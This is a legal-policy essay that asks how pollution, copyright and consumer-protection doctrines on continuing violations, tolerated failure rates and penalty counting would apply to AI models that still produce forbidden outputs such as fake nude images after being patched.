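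The court held that the farms were in violation when the groups sued, although more than a year and a half separated the July 1997 spill from the next one. One worker set up the sprayers at the bottom of a slope, others set pump timers wrongly, and on one day a worker failed to turn up. But the trial judge traced all five spills to a shortage of competent technicians, which existed before and after the complaint. The later spills showed that the farms had not removed the risk.

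The trial judge also found that the farms had made genuine and timely efforts to fix their problems. The farms argued that they should not count as violators while making such efforts, since otherwise they would have to eliminate all human error. The Fourth Circuit replied that liability under the Act is strict, so good faith is no defence. It noted that the farms had changed how they hired and organised staff after February 2000 and had no further spills, which suggested that they could have complied all along.

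If the law forbids an output no matter how careful the provider is, an AI provider that promptly patches its model after every complaint is in much the same position as the farms. Its violation continues despite the patches as long as more failures remain likely.

Under these rulings, a defendant's record after it is sued can hurt it more than help it, since Murphy Farms' later spills counted against it while Gwaltney got no credit for later compliance. Giving no credit made some sense for a meat-packing plant. If Gwaltney had a 50% chance of a breach that winter, it would have got through without one half the time, so a clean winter proved little. But for a model that handles 50 million requests a day, even one clean day would be strong evidence that p is well below 1 in a million, if somebody was checking the outputs. A court applying the test to a busy AI service should therefore consider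 the later record even when it favours the provider. It would have some precedent for looking beyond the filing date, since Wiygul cites a Massachusetts judge who in 1990 assessed the likelihood of recurrence as of the trial.

### Same cause or same symptom?

The environmental groups wanted Gwaltney to pay for the old chlorine breaches too, arguing that the company was still violating the permit as a whole. The Fourth Circuit refused and cut the penalty to $289,822, the amount for nitrogen. The court treated each parameter, or thing the permit limits, separately. The chlorine and nitrogen problems came from different equipment and needed different repairs, and Gwaltney had clearly solved the chlorine problem long before the suit.

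The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, thought this rule slightly too narrow. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Texaco* (1993), reproduced on the case-law site Syfert, the trial judge had found that a Texaco oil refinery exceeded its permit limits 414 times between 1983 and 1991. Of these, 42 came after the complaint, 323 were earlier breaches of the same limits, and 49 were earlier breaches of other limits. The Third Circuit held that a single breach after the complaint is conclusive proof that earlier breaches of the same limit were ongoing, so the case could include the 323 earlier breaches.

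The court also allowed plaintiffs to connect breaches of different limits by proving that "the same inadequately corrected source of trouble" is likely to cause them. One flaw in a refinery's treatment process can raise the levels of several pollutants at different times, and a company should not escape liability because the flaw shows up in a different measurement each time. But the Third Circuit refused to let plaintiffs sue over every past breach of a permit just because one breach was ongoing. That would have let private citizens claim penalties for problems a company had fixed, perhaps under a settlement in which the government had agreed not to ask for penalties.

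For an AI model, the closest equivalent of a parameter is probably a category of forbidden output, such as fake nude images of real people. The rules then give these answers when a model fails again after a patch:

| The new failure | Fourth Circuit (1989) | Third Circuit (1993) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of output, same cause | Old violation | Old violation |
| Same kind of output, different cause | Probably the old violation | Old violation |
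| Different kind of output, same cause | Separate violation | Old violation |
| Different kind of output, different cause | Separate violation | Separate violation |

A new jailbreak that produces the same kind of image as before would therefore usually continue the old violation, even if the provider had closed the old route. The provider might argue that the new route is a different fault, as chlorine was from nitrogen, but the Fourth Circuit was distinguishing between two pollutants. Under either court's rule, nitrogen from a cold lagoon and nitrogen from a broken pump would count towards the same limit.

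The provider's argument is stronger when the new failure is independent of the old one. Suppose a company stops its model from making nude images, and a year later it connects a new image editor that makes them. It seems harsh to say that the old violation continued all year. An Ohio court that Wiygul cites was more lenient than the Third Circuit on a similar point. It did not accept that a later breach of an ammonia limit was enough to suggest that earlier breaches of that limit had been ongoing.

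If the outputs differ, the result depends on how broadly a court describes the cause. A provider will say that the cause was one wording that got past a filter. A plaintiff will say that the model can still make the forbidden material and that the provider blocks only the wordings it has already seen. The hog-farm ruling favours the plaintiff, since the court treated the staff shortage behind the individual mistakes as the cause. But a staff shortage is easier to prove than a weakness in a model's training. Wiygul complained that even the Third Circuit's rule could force environmental groups, which often have little money, to pay for expensive technical investigations. Finding the common cause of two jailbreaks could cost even more, and the provider would hold most of the evidence.

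### How traffic changes the answer

To apply "no real likelihood of repetition" to a model, a court needs to know how often the model fails, how many requests it gets and how far ahead to look. The chance of at least one more forbidden output is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is now the number of requests over the chosen period. The table shows that chance when p is 1 in a million:

| Requests a day | Within a day | Within 30 days | Within a year |
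|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 50 million | Practically certain | Practically certain | Practically certain |

How far ahead a court looks matters a good deal for small services. At 1,000 requests a day, a repetition looks unlikely within a month, but the chance is 31% within a year and 84% within five years. The pollution rulings set no period. The evidence about Gwaltney concerned the coming winter, while the hog farms' next spill came more than a year after the lawsuit, so a court that borrows the test should probably look at least a year ahead. Over one year, a model with 1,000 requests a day would still be in violation, because a 31% chance is surely a real likelihood, though a model with 100 requests a day might not be.

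The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but p often changes. Suppose p is normally 1 in 100 million for a service with 1,000 requests a day, but a jailbreak circulates for one week and raises it to 1 in 10,000. The chance of a forbidden output that week is about 50%. In the rest of the year it is less than 0.4%. A provider that points to months of good results before the jailbreak makes the same mistake Gwaltney would have made by relying on its summer record. The estimate of p, which is hard to make for rare failures, should therefore cover bad weeks as well as ordinary ones.

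The citizen-suit section aims to prevent future harm, and a busy service will harm more people. At 50 million requests a day there will be about 50 forbidden outputs tomorrow, while at 1,000 a day there will be one about every three years. So there is a good reason, odd as it seems, why the same model could be in violation at one company and not at another just because the first has more customers.

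But making a provider's status depend on traffic has bad consequences. A provider could end its violation by losing customers, without fixing anything. A developer could also license the model to 50,000 businesses that each handle 1,000 requests a day. Each business would have a 31% chance of producing a forbidden output in a year, but together they would produce 50 forbidden outputs a day. A court could deal with this by adding up all the traffic that one company controls.

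Large providers would also face an extremely strict standard. To keep the yearly chance of repetition below 5%, a service with 1,000 requests a day needs a p of about 1 in 7 million, and a service with 50 million a day needs about 1 in 356 billion. The standard tightens with volume because a chatbot can fail on every request. Water permits largely avoid this problem. Texaco's refinery, for example, could exceed each daily limit only once a day at each outlet, however much it discharged.

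Scalia's approach, under which the violation lasts until the company eliminates its cause, doesn't depend on traffic. But a language model provider may be unable to meet that standard, since it can rarely show that it has removed every route to a forbidden output. A better approach would be to decide whether the violation continues by comparing p with a tolerated rate, as some pollution permits do with their statistical limits, though the *Gwaltney* rulings don't provide such a rate. Traffic would then affect the size of the penalty and the urgency of a court order.

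### Differences between rivers and chatbots

The *Gwaltney* test is an interpretation of a few words in the Clean Water Act's provision on who may sue. Private citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations, but the government can, so a company may owe penalties long after it has stopped being "in violation". Other laws are worded differently, and a European court deciding when a "continuing or repeated" infringement ceased, for instance, would not have to follow the Fourth Circuit.

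The polluters' own measurements also made these cases much easier to prove. Gwaltney and Texaco had to sample their wastewater and file reports, and Texaco's reports were public. The plaintiffs could find most of the breaches in the reports, and the dispute was about what would happen next. An AI provider holds its system's logs, but outsiders mostly see the outputs that users choose to publish. Many fake nude images never become public, so an apparent gap between violations may just be a period when nobody reported one.

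Unlike Gwaltney's lagoon, an AI model has users who try to make it fail. They share the methods that work, so a patched model may become more likely to fail even if nothing in it changes after the patch. This makes it harder for a provider to show that repetition is unlikely. A plaintiff can also cause the next violation, a problem that did not arise in the pollution cases. If p, the chance that an ordinary request produces a forbidden output, is 1 in a million, someone who sends 3 million requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one, and a good jailbreak may need only a few tries. Under the Third Circuit's rule, one such output after the complaint could prove that the violation was ongoing, so a court would have to decide whether an output the plaintiff caused should count. The Munich court in the song lyrics case held OpenAI responsible for outputs that followed from simple prompts,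 and on that reasoning an output that took an elaborate attack would be weaker proof.

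## Does one bad output break the rule, or only too high a rate?

Under the *Gwaltney* test, a violation continues as long as another breach is likely. Whether a bad output is a breach depends on the kind of duty. A provider breaks an outcome duty whenever the forbidden result occurs. A process duty requires adequate measures, so one bad result doesn't necessarily break it. A provider breaks a rate duty only when failures exceed a stated frequency. If a patched model still gives 50 forbidden outputs a day, its provider breaks an outcome duty each time but may still be complying with a process or rate duty.

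### Napster's 99% filter

Napster's software let people copy music from one another's computers, and the company ran a central index of the files on offer. Record companies sued it for copyright infringement. In 2001 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, ordered Napster to block every song the companies had notified it about. A notice had to include the song's title, the performer and the name of at least one indexed file containing it. Napster's first filter compared file names, so users could get past it by changing the spelling. In late June the company switched to a filter that recognised recordings by their sound. Some songs still got through, so on 1 July Napster suspended file transfers while it worked on the problem.

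On 11 July, Napster told Patel that it was ready to start again. In a statement that day, Napster (2001) said its new filter was over 99% effective. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* gives the figure as 99.4% and reports that Patel found it insufficient. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, instead cited an error rate of 0.02%, because music industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files. Both figures can be right, since the first is probably the share of protected songs that the filter caught, while the second is a share of all the files, most of which were never in dispute.

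Cohen said that, according to the engineers, the filter would never reach zero errors. The music industry's lawyer replied that even one unauthorised song could reach millions of people. Patel ordered the service to stay offline and told Napster, "The standard is, to get it down to zero."

Judge Robert Beezer upheld Judge Patel's order for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002). Napster had complained of a new "zero tolerance" standard. Beezer answered that the standard covered only songs for which Napster had received proper notice, and that for those songs it had to do "everything feasible". Napster's new filter still missed some of them, and Patel had found that the company could do more to improve it. The court also rejected Napster's argument that its duty to police went only as far as its existing architecture allowed.

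A filter that misses 0.6% of songs might be the best that anyone can build, and it would then meet a standard of "everything feasible" but not a standard of "zero". The Ninth Circuit didn't have to choose between these standards because Patel had found room for improvement. It was also reviewing her order only for an abuse of discretion. The ruling therefore supports a fairly narrow rule that a court may keep a service offline while known violations continue and the provider could still reduce them.

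In 2007 another California judge, Stephen Wilson, declined to require a file-sharing company to prevent all infringement. Film and music companies had won a case against StreamCast, whose Morpheus program let people swap files, and they wanted Morpheus off the market until it had a filter that could "exhaustively" prevent infringement. Wilson found that no such filter existed, so the order they sought would have effectively banned a program that also had lawful uses. He decided to require an imperfect filter instead, although Out-Law commented that this could have the same effect as a ban.

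AI providers now make Cohen's argument. xAI, for example, has told courts that nobody can fully guarantee prevention. The argument is irrelevant under a strict outcome duty, because no value of p above zero complies. A busy provider can end the violation only by switching the feature off.

Napster also had an easier task than an AI provider, because it could compare files with a list of known recordings, whereas an image model makes new pictures that no list can contain in advance. But a notice system might work to protect individual people. Someone who discovers a fake nude of herself could send the provider a photograph, and the provider could then refuse to edit any picture that shows her face. This would give her something close to an outcome duty without requiring the provider to guarantee the same for everyone. However, the provider would have to store facial data about people whose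 privacy has already been violated.

### Duties to have safeguards

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services whose users share content with one another to run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to minimise how long the most serious kinds of illegal content stay up, and to remove illegal content swiftly once the service knows about it. The Act applies to a fake nude once somebody posts it on such a service. What is proportionate depends partly on the service's risk assessment and size. A service that follows the relevant measures in the codes of practice issued by Ofcom, the regulator, counts as complying. A service can therefore comply with the Act even if illegal images appear on it fairly often.

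The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools also mostly concerns safeguards. It prohibits supplying or using certain AI systems, not individual images as such. Supplying a system intended to make such images breaks the ban whatever its safeguards. Supplying any other system breaks it only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are missing. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

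Unlike a provider, a business or other organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The preamble expressly excludes accidental generation.

According to Slaughter and May, an earlier version from the European Parliament would have exempted companies with "effective" safety measures. Because effectiveness is judged by results, that wording might have led regulators to look mainly at p. The final wording gives more weight to what a provider can reasonably do, though the safeguards must still "reliably prevent" the material.

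During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when somebody jailbreaks their systems. The regulation gives providers only part of that protection, because they must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. A jailbreak that anyone can type into a chat window would probably count against the provider, while one that requires retraining the model probably would not.

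Under a process duty, p is evidence about the safeguards. If a patched system still produces 50 forbidden images a day, a regulator would want to know whether competent providers of similar systems do better. The preamble ties adequate safeguards to the state of the art, so a provider whose system stays at a p of 1 in a million may comply today and be in breach two years later, if its rivals have reached 1 in 100 million by then.

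A violation of this kind can also end while the system still produces some forbidden outputs. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the prohibited practices must stop by 2 December 2026. A provider could meet that deadline by adding adequate safeguards, without withdrawing its system or eliminating every forbidden image.

The provider's response to a bad output also matters, because the safeguards must "correct observed or reported misuse". A provider could breach the rule by ignoring a report about an image, even if producing that image was not a breach. This requirement also suggests that safeguards which were adequate at launch are not enough forever, since people can hardly report misuse of a system before its launch. A provider could argue otherwise, because the AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time.

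### Limits that allow for a bad day

American water pollution law provides a way to set a numeric limit based on good practice. Even a well-run treatment plant discharges more on some days than on others. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for an industry, it studies plants that use good technology and operate it properly. It usually sets the daily limit at the 99th percentile of their daily results, the level these plants stay below on 99% of days. It usually sets the limit for monthly averages at the 95th percentile.

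The calculation often assumes that the logarithms of the daily results follow a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms, the 99th percentile is the long-term average multiplied by exp(2.33σ − σ²/2). For a plant that averages 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, with σ at 0.5, the daily limit is about 28 milligrams per litre, so a day at twice the average still complies.

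Strictly speaking, these limits don't impose a rate duty, because each exceedance is a violation. A plant exactly as good as the ones the EPA studied would exceed the daily limit about once in 100 days, or three or four times a year. But the EPA treats the percentile as a way to calculate the limit, and it expects operators to comply every day. The law allows for ordinary variation by setting a higher limit, not by permitting a certain number of breaches.

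A regulator could do something similar with p. Suppose well-run image generators average 1 forbidden output in 10 million requests and stay below 3 in 10 million on 99% of days, so the regulator sets the daily limit at 3 in 10 million. A service with 50 million requests a day may produce up to 15 forbidden images daily. The patched system produces 50 a day, so it is in violation. The violation ends when the system gets down to 15 a day, even though forbidden images keep appearing.

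Whether a service violates a rate limit can depend on the averaging period. Suppose the limit is 3 failures per 10 million requests, and a service normally fails once per 10 million. A jailbreak then circulates for one week and raises the rate to 10 per 10 million. If traffic is steady, the service's daily average exceeds the limit on all seven days, but its yearly average is only about 1.2 per 10 million, which is below the limit. A short period is better for detecting such episodes, though measuring a very low rate takes a lot of data.

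The method also depends on the industry being well run, because if every provider has poor safeguards, the 99th percentile of their results will be a lax limit.

### China's 90% pass mark

China has gone furthest in setting numerical pass marks for generative AI, but its first proposal was much closer to zero tolerance. Under draft rules published in April 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, a provider that discovered a forbidden output, or received a user's report of one, would have had to filter such content. It would also have had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, by retraining or similar means. Read literally, the draft would have made a single repeat after the three months a breach, however rare such outputs had become.

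The final rules, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, dropped both the deadline and the requirement to prevent any repeat. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, take corrective measures such as retraining, and report to the authorities. The duty is now mainly to respond properly, so a repeat might show that the correction was inadequate, but it is no longer automatically a breach.

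The percentages come from technical documents that support these rules. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that an early draft gave the Interim Measures "more specific and practical requirements". China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted a final version in February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That version already had a 90% pass mark for generated content. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets these tests for a model's answers:

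| What the test measures | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content free of 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 15 |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 15 |

The deployed system's p over all traffic may be far below 10%, though the test doesn't measure how far. A 10% failure rate in ordinary use would be appalling, since 50 million requests a day would give 5 million bad outputs. But the test questions come from a bank that providers build to cover the 31 risks, so they should be much riskier than normal traffic. The standard also applies the 90% to the model's original output, before any other processing, and filters can catch some of the failures before a user sees them.

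A more serious weakness is that the pass marks combine very different risks. The 31 risks include promoting terrorism, infringing copyright and, for services such as medical information, giving merely unhelpful answers. The bank for testing generated content needs at least 2,000 questions, but as few as 50 may concern terrorism and extremism. A model that failed all 50 and nothing else would score about 97.5% and pass. It could also pass the refusal test. That bank needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse, but only 20 have to concern any one risk, so the model could answer all 20 on terrorism and still refuse about 96% of the total.

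The standard does prevent a provider from reducing bad outputs by making its model refuse almost everything, at least on the subjects in the test, because it limits wrongful refusals to 5%. A provider must also reassess the model after important updates and promptly deal with safety problems it finds while the model is in use.

Passing these tests does not make the remaining failures lawful. GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard that officials use mainly to register and evaluate services. The Interim Measures still apply to each output and make the provider responsible as a producer of online content. A Chinese provider can therefore pass with 95% and still face action from regulators over one illegal answer, especially if the provider does nothing about it.

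### Impossible standards and known victims

Zero tolerance has some advantages. A court can apply it without estimating p, and a provider can't escape it by choosing a set of requests that makes its failure rate look low. It also puts the cost of failures on the company that profits from the service. When providers say that zero is impossible, as they often do, they usually mean that it's impossible while the feature stays available to everyone. Napster, for example, could have met Patel's standard indefinitely by staying offline.

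But if every provider of a general-purpose model is always in breach, regulators have to choose whom to punish, and the rule gives them no basis for choosing. A company that cuts its failures from 500 a day to 50 is treated the same as one that does nothing, unless the penalty reflects the difference. Providers would also have a strong incentive to refuse harmless requests.

A tolerated rate avoids these problems by accepting in advance that there will be victims, and the regulator knows roughly how many. A woman whose picture is among the forbidden outputs is just as harmed when p is within the limit. If the service doubles its traffic at the same p, the number of victims doubles and the provider still complies. An AI regulator could limit the number of forbidden outputs as well as their rate, just as water permits often limit a pollutant's total weight as well as its concentration.

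The law can ease this conflict by applying one duty for penalties and another for compensation. The EU's nudification ban leaves in place national remedies that protect people's image, privacy and dignity. A national court could therefore order compensation for a fake nude even if the provider's safeguards satisfied the regulator. But national law would have to allow such a claim without proof of fault, and the victim would have to discover the image.

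### Should severity decide?

Whether existing rules demand zero violations depends more on what a company knew and had already done than on how bad the violations are. Patel required Napster to cut infringement of pop songs to zero, while the EU accepts "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against child sexual abuse material. Napster had received notice of each song, and the courts had already found that it was probably breaking the law. The EU's ban applies to every provider, including those that have never produced a forbidden image.

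Severity should still affect the rate a regulator tolerates. If one kind of output does 1,000 times as much harm as another, a regulator that wanted to limit the expected harm from each equally would tolerate the more harmful kind one-thousandth as often. Such a rule needs a separate limit for each kind of output, which China's combined pass mark lacks. The rule also never gives a limit of exactly zero, however severe the harm.

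A limit of zero violations is justified when the harm is severe and can be prevented without losing much of value. A provider could stop its model from editing photographs of real people altogether. Users would lose some harmless uses, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture, but few people would suffer much. Conversations about suicide are just as serious, and a provider could avoid every dangerous reply by refusing to discuss the subject, but that would fail the many users whom a good reply might have helped. For such conversations, a strict limit on the rate, with a duty to respond quickly to each known failure, makes more sense than zero.

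Notice is a better reason than severity alone for treating a single bad output as a violation, rather than only too high a rate. Before anyone complains, a provider can only reduce the risk to an unknown group of people. Once it knows that its model has produced a fake nude of a particular woman, it can take measures to protect her, and it has much less excuse if the model produces another one of her.

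## How many violations are a million bad outputs?

When a law sets a penalty for each violation, a court often has to decide what counts as one. Suppose a model produces 500 forbidden images a day for 2,000 days, a million in all. A court could count each image, each person pictured, each day, the model or the whole course of conduct as one violation. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion if the court counted images, $5 million if it counted days and $2,500 if it counted the model.

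### Counting communications

California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law each allow a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but neither defines a violation. The California Court of Appeal's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) concerns Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that sold pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. A trial judge found that Ethicon had misled doctors and patients about serious risks over 17 years, and counted every deceptive instruction leaflet and marketing communication as a violation. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* puts the count at 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to almost $344 million.

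The Court of Appeal rejected Ethicon's argument that the judge should have counted days, or used a figure based on how often women needed another operation. Ethicon had aimed its material at surgeons and at patients with particular conditions, so each communication gave it an opportunity for gain.

The court contrasted this with *Olson*, a 1979 case about an estate agent's misleading newspaper advertisement. Prosecutors wanted to base the count on the newspaper's circulation. For the *Los Angeles Times* alone, the penalty could have exceeded $2.5 billion under each law, and the *Olson* court held that this would violate the constitutional right to due process. It preferred one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. But in a 1993 case, another court counted every letter a lawyer had mailed to homeowners, because he had targeted them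 individually.

AI outputs are more like the letters than the newspaper, since the provider's system makes each one at a particular user's request. But the link between each output and the provider's gain is weaker. A forbidden image may help keep a paying subscriber, but a provider could say that an image for a free user earned it almost nothing.

Counting outputs also requires evidence of what they contained. The Court of Appeal cut Ethicon's penalty by about $42 million, to $302 million, because the state hadn't proved what Ethicon's staff said in thousands of sales conversations. But the court accepted an estimate of the number of printed brochures, although Ethicon objected that the state's accountant had extrapolated from one salesperson's history. Ethicon had admitted that it couldn't work out how many brochures it had distributed. A state could similarly estimate a model's forbidden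 outputs from a random sample of its logs. A provider without logs would struggle to dispute the estimate.

### Counting people

Some laws set penalties per person affected. California's *Civil Code section 1798.503*, part of a law on age signals that covers operating systems and app stores, sets a penalty of up to $2,500 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one.

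A jury may also count people when deciding how many times a company broke a general consumer law. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety on its platforms. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's team had posed as children online and documented the sexual solicitations they received. The jury found far more violations than any such investigation could document. According to MLex, it found 37,500 and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each, and a similar finding on another claim doubled the total to $375 million.

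Quartz reports that, according to a juror, the panel estimated that 37,500 New Mexico teenagers may have suffered harm. The state had asked for about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month. The jury and the state both counted teenagers, but the state's figure was more than five times the jury's.

Counting one violation per person has a serious drawback for fake nude images. If a model produces 100 images of one woman, a court would find one violation, and the provider would face no extra penalty for the last 99 images, even if she complained after the first.

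### Counting days

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can seek penalties from a company that breaks one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The company must have known its conduct was unlawful, or the circumstances must imply that it knew. If the breach is a continuing failure to comply, the FTC Act treats "each day of continuance of such failure" as a separate violation (15 U.S.C. 45(m)(1)(C)). From 17 January 2025, the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

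A daily rule of this kind doesn't cover every repeated breach. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods Corporation* (1975, reproduced on vLex), a federal court applied a similar clause in the Clayton Act, a competition statute, to illegal discounts. The clause set a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation and counted each day of a "continuing failure or neglect to obey" an order (quoted on Midpage). The court accepted daily counting for violations that continue until somebody acts to end them. But an illegal discount is over once the sale is complete, so the court held that these violations should be counted by sale.

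On this reasoning, a forbidden output resembles the discount because it is complete within seconds. A lack of safeguards, however, continues until the provider adds them. A court would therefore count violations by output under an outcome duty and by day under a process duty.

Some laws avoid the dispute by counting violations by the day. California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers to help people identify AI-generated content, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* makes each day in violation "a discrete violation". A court can also order a daily penalty, as a Dutch court did with xAI.

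### Curable and uncurable violations in Texas

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has separate penalties for violations that a company can cure and those it can't. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* sets these amounts:

- A curable violation costs $10,000 to $12,000.
- An uncurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000.
- A continued violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 for each day it continues.

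Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, and only after notifying the company and waiting 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement saying so. The company must also document how it cured the violation and change its internal policies as needed "to reasonably prevent further violation".

The Act doesn't explain what it means to cure a violation that occurs at random. A provider whose patch cut forbidden images from 500 a day to 50 could argue that the Act requires only reasonable prevention. The attorney general could reply that something still happening 50 times a day is not cured. If each image is a violation, it may be impossible to cure, because the provider can't take back an image that a user has already downloaded. A provider might call every image a separate, finished act so that old claims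 expire, but in Texas it would then risk owing at least $80,000 per image.

The Act's penalty for falsely claiming a cure, which breaches the written statement, is fairly low at $10,000 to $12,000. This is the same as the penalty for a curable violation, although the attorney general could presumably then also sue over the original violation.

The Act would rarely apply to the images in this example. It bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing unlawful sexual images, and a general-purpose image generator has many other uses. The Act also protects a defendant when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, or when the defendant discovers a violation through user feedback or testing. Because the ban concerns developing or distributing a system, the most natural way to count violations is by system, so one model would be one violation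 however many images it produced.

These limits may help explain why Texas relied on an older law when it sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued under its deceptive trade practices laws and wants up to $10,000 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail. A court could then count misleading statements, as in the Ethicon case, rather than ChatGPT's outputs.

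### Penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Neither law makes a bad output a violation in itself. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which the state can then check. The penalties follow from that approach. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for any of these failures:

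- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a statement that the law prohibits
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow its own safety framework

The RAISE Act penalises the same failures. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The earlier version allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

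Neither penalty clause specifies whether a lasting failure is one violation or many. Suppose a developer ignores its own framework for 30 days. If that counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million in either state. If each day counts as a separate violation, the maximum is $30 million in California and $88 million in New York, where the limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

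The single count seems the better reading, because legislators in New York and California wrote daily penalties elsewhere but not here. The New York bill sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, and California's AI Transparency Act also sets penalties by the day.

The European Union's AI Act caps fines rather than multiplying a fixed amount by the number of violations. For prohibited practices, which now include the supply of certain nudification tools, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In setting the amount, authorities consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement and, where appropriate, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a maximum of €700 million whether the infringement lasts a month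 or a year. The longer infringement should bring a higher fine, but the Act has no formula for how much higher. The effect of duration is more predictable for EU cartel fines, because the European Commission's guidelines multiply part of the fine by the number of years the infringement lasted.

### Thirty days before and after a patch

In the running example, the deployed system produces 500 forbidden outputs a day before the patch and 50 a day afterwards. That makes 15,000 outputs in the 30 days before the patch and 1,500 in the 30 days after it. Suppose the outputs show 6,000 different people before the patch and 1,000 after it. The table applies amounts from several laws to these facts, leaving aside whether each law would cover such images:

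| What the court counts | Amount for each | 30 days before | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, at the maximum in California's consumer laws | $2,500 | $37.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Outputs, at the FTC maximum | $53,088 | $796 million | $79.6 million |
| Outputs, as uncurable violations in Texas | $80,000 to $200,000 | $1.2 billion to $3 billion | $120 million to $300 million |
| People, at California's negligent rate for age signals | $2,500 | $15 million | $2.5 million |
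| Days, at the FTC maximum | $53,088 | $1.59 million | $1.59 million |
| Days, as a continued violation in Texas | $2,000 to $40,000 | $60,000 to $1.2 million | $60,000 to $1.2 million |
| One model, as a curable violation in Texas | $10,000 to $12,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

Under daily counting, the patch doesn't reduce the number of violations, even though it prevented 13,500 forbidden outputs in a month. The size of the service doesn't affect the count either, so a company whose model produces half a million forbidden images a day would owe the same as one whose model produces 50.

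A further patch would barely reduce the number of days with a violation until violations became very rare. If outputs arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, the expected number of days with at least one, out of 30, is 30 × (1 − exp(−λ)). That is practically all 30 days at 50 outputs a day, 29.8 at five a day, 19 at one a day, and about 3 at one every ten days. Even that last reduction would not lower the count if the court followed the *Gwaltney* approach and treated the violation as ongoing on days without a bad output.

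If each bad output counts as a violation, any reduction in bad outputs lowers the total penalty, but the totals soon become absurd. The penalty for a million bad outputs would be at least $80 billion at the Texas rate for uncurable violations, or $53 billion at the FTC maximum.

A daily penalty with a wide range is a reasonable compromise. A Texas court could impose $40,000 a day before the patch and $4,000 a day after it, so 30 days would total $1.2 million at the first rate and $120,000 at the second. The number of outputs would determine how serious each day was, without multiplying the penalty thousands of times. But the maximum of $40,000 a day is trivial for a large provider, so a legislature that adopted this approach would need to set a much higher maximum.

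### How courts keep totals down

Judges can choose a larger unit, as the *Olson* court did when it refused to count a newspaper's whole circulation. They can also impose a smaller penalty for each violation. The judge in the Ethicon case could have imposed the $2,500 per violation that the state requested, but chose half that after considering factors such as the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the misconduct. The FTC Act likewise tells courts to consider a company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. Courts have less freedom in Texas because the state's Act sets minimum amounts, so a judge who finds 15,000 uncurable violations can't go below $1.2 billion without a constitutional reason.

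The constitutional limits on penalties are loose. The Court of Appeal tested Ethicon's penalty against the bans on excessive fines in the US and California constitutions. It considered how culpable Ethicon was, how the penalty compared with the harm and with penalties under similar laws, and whether the company could pay. The reduced penalty of $302 million was less than half of 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth, which was more than $70.4 billion. The court acknowledged that a federal law on medical devices capped comparable penalties at $1 million, which counted in Ethicon's favour, but it found that the other factors outweighed this and upheld the reduced penalty.

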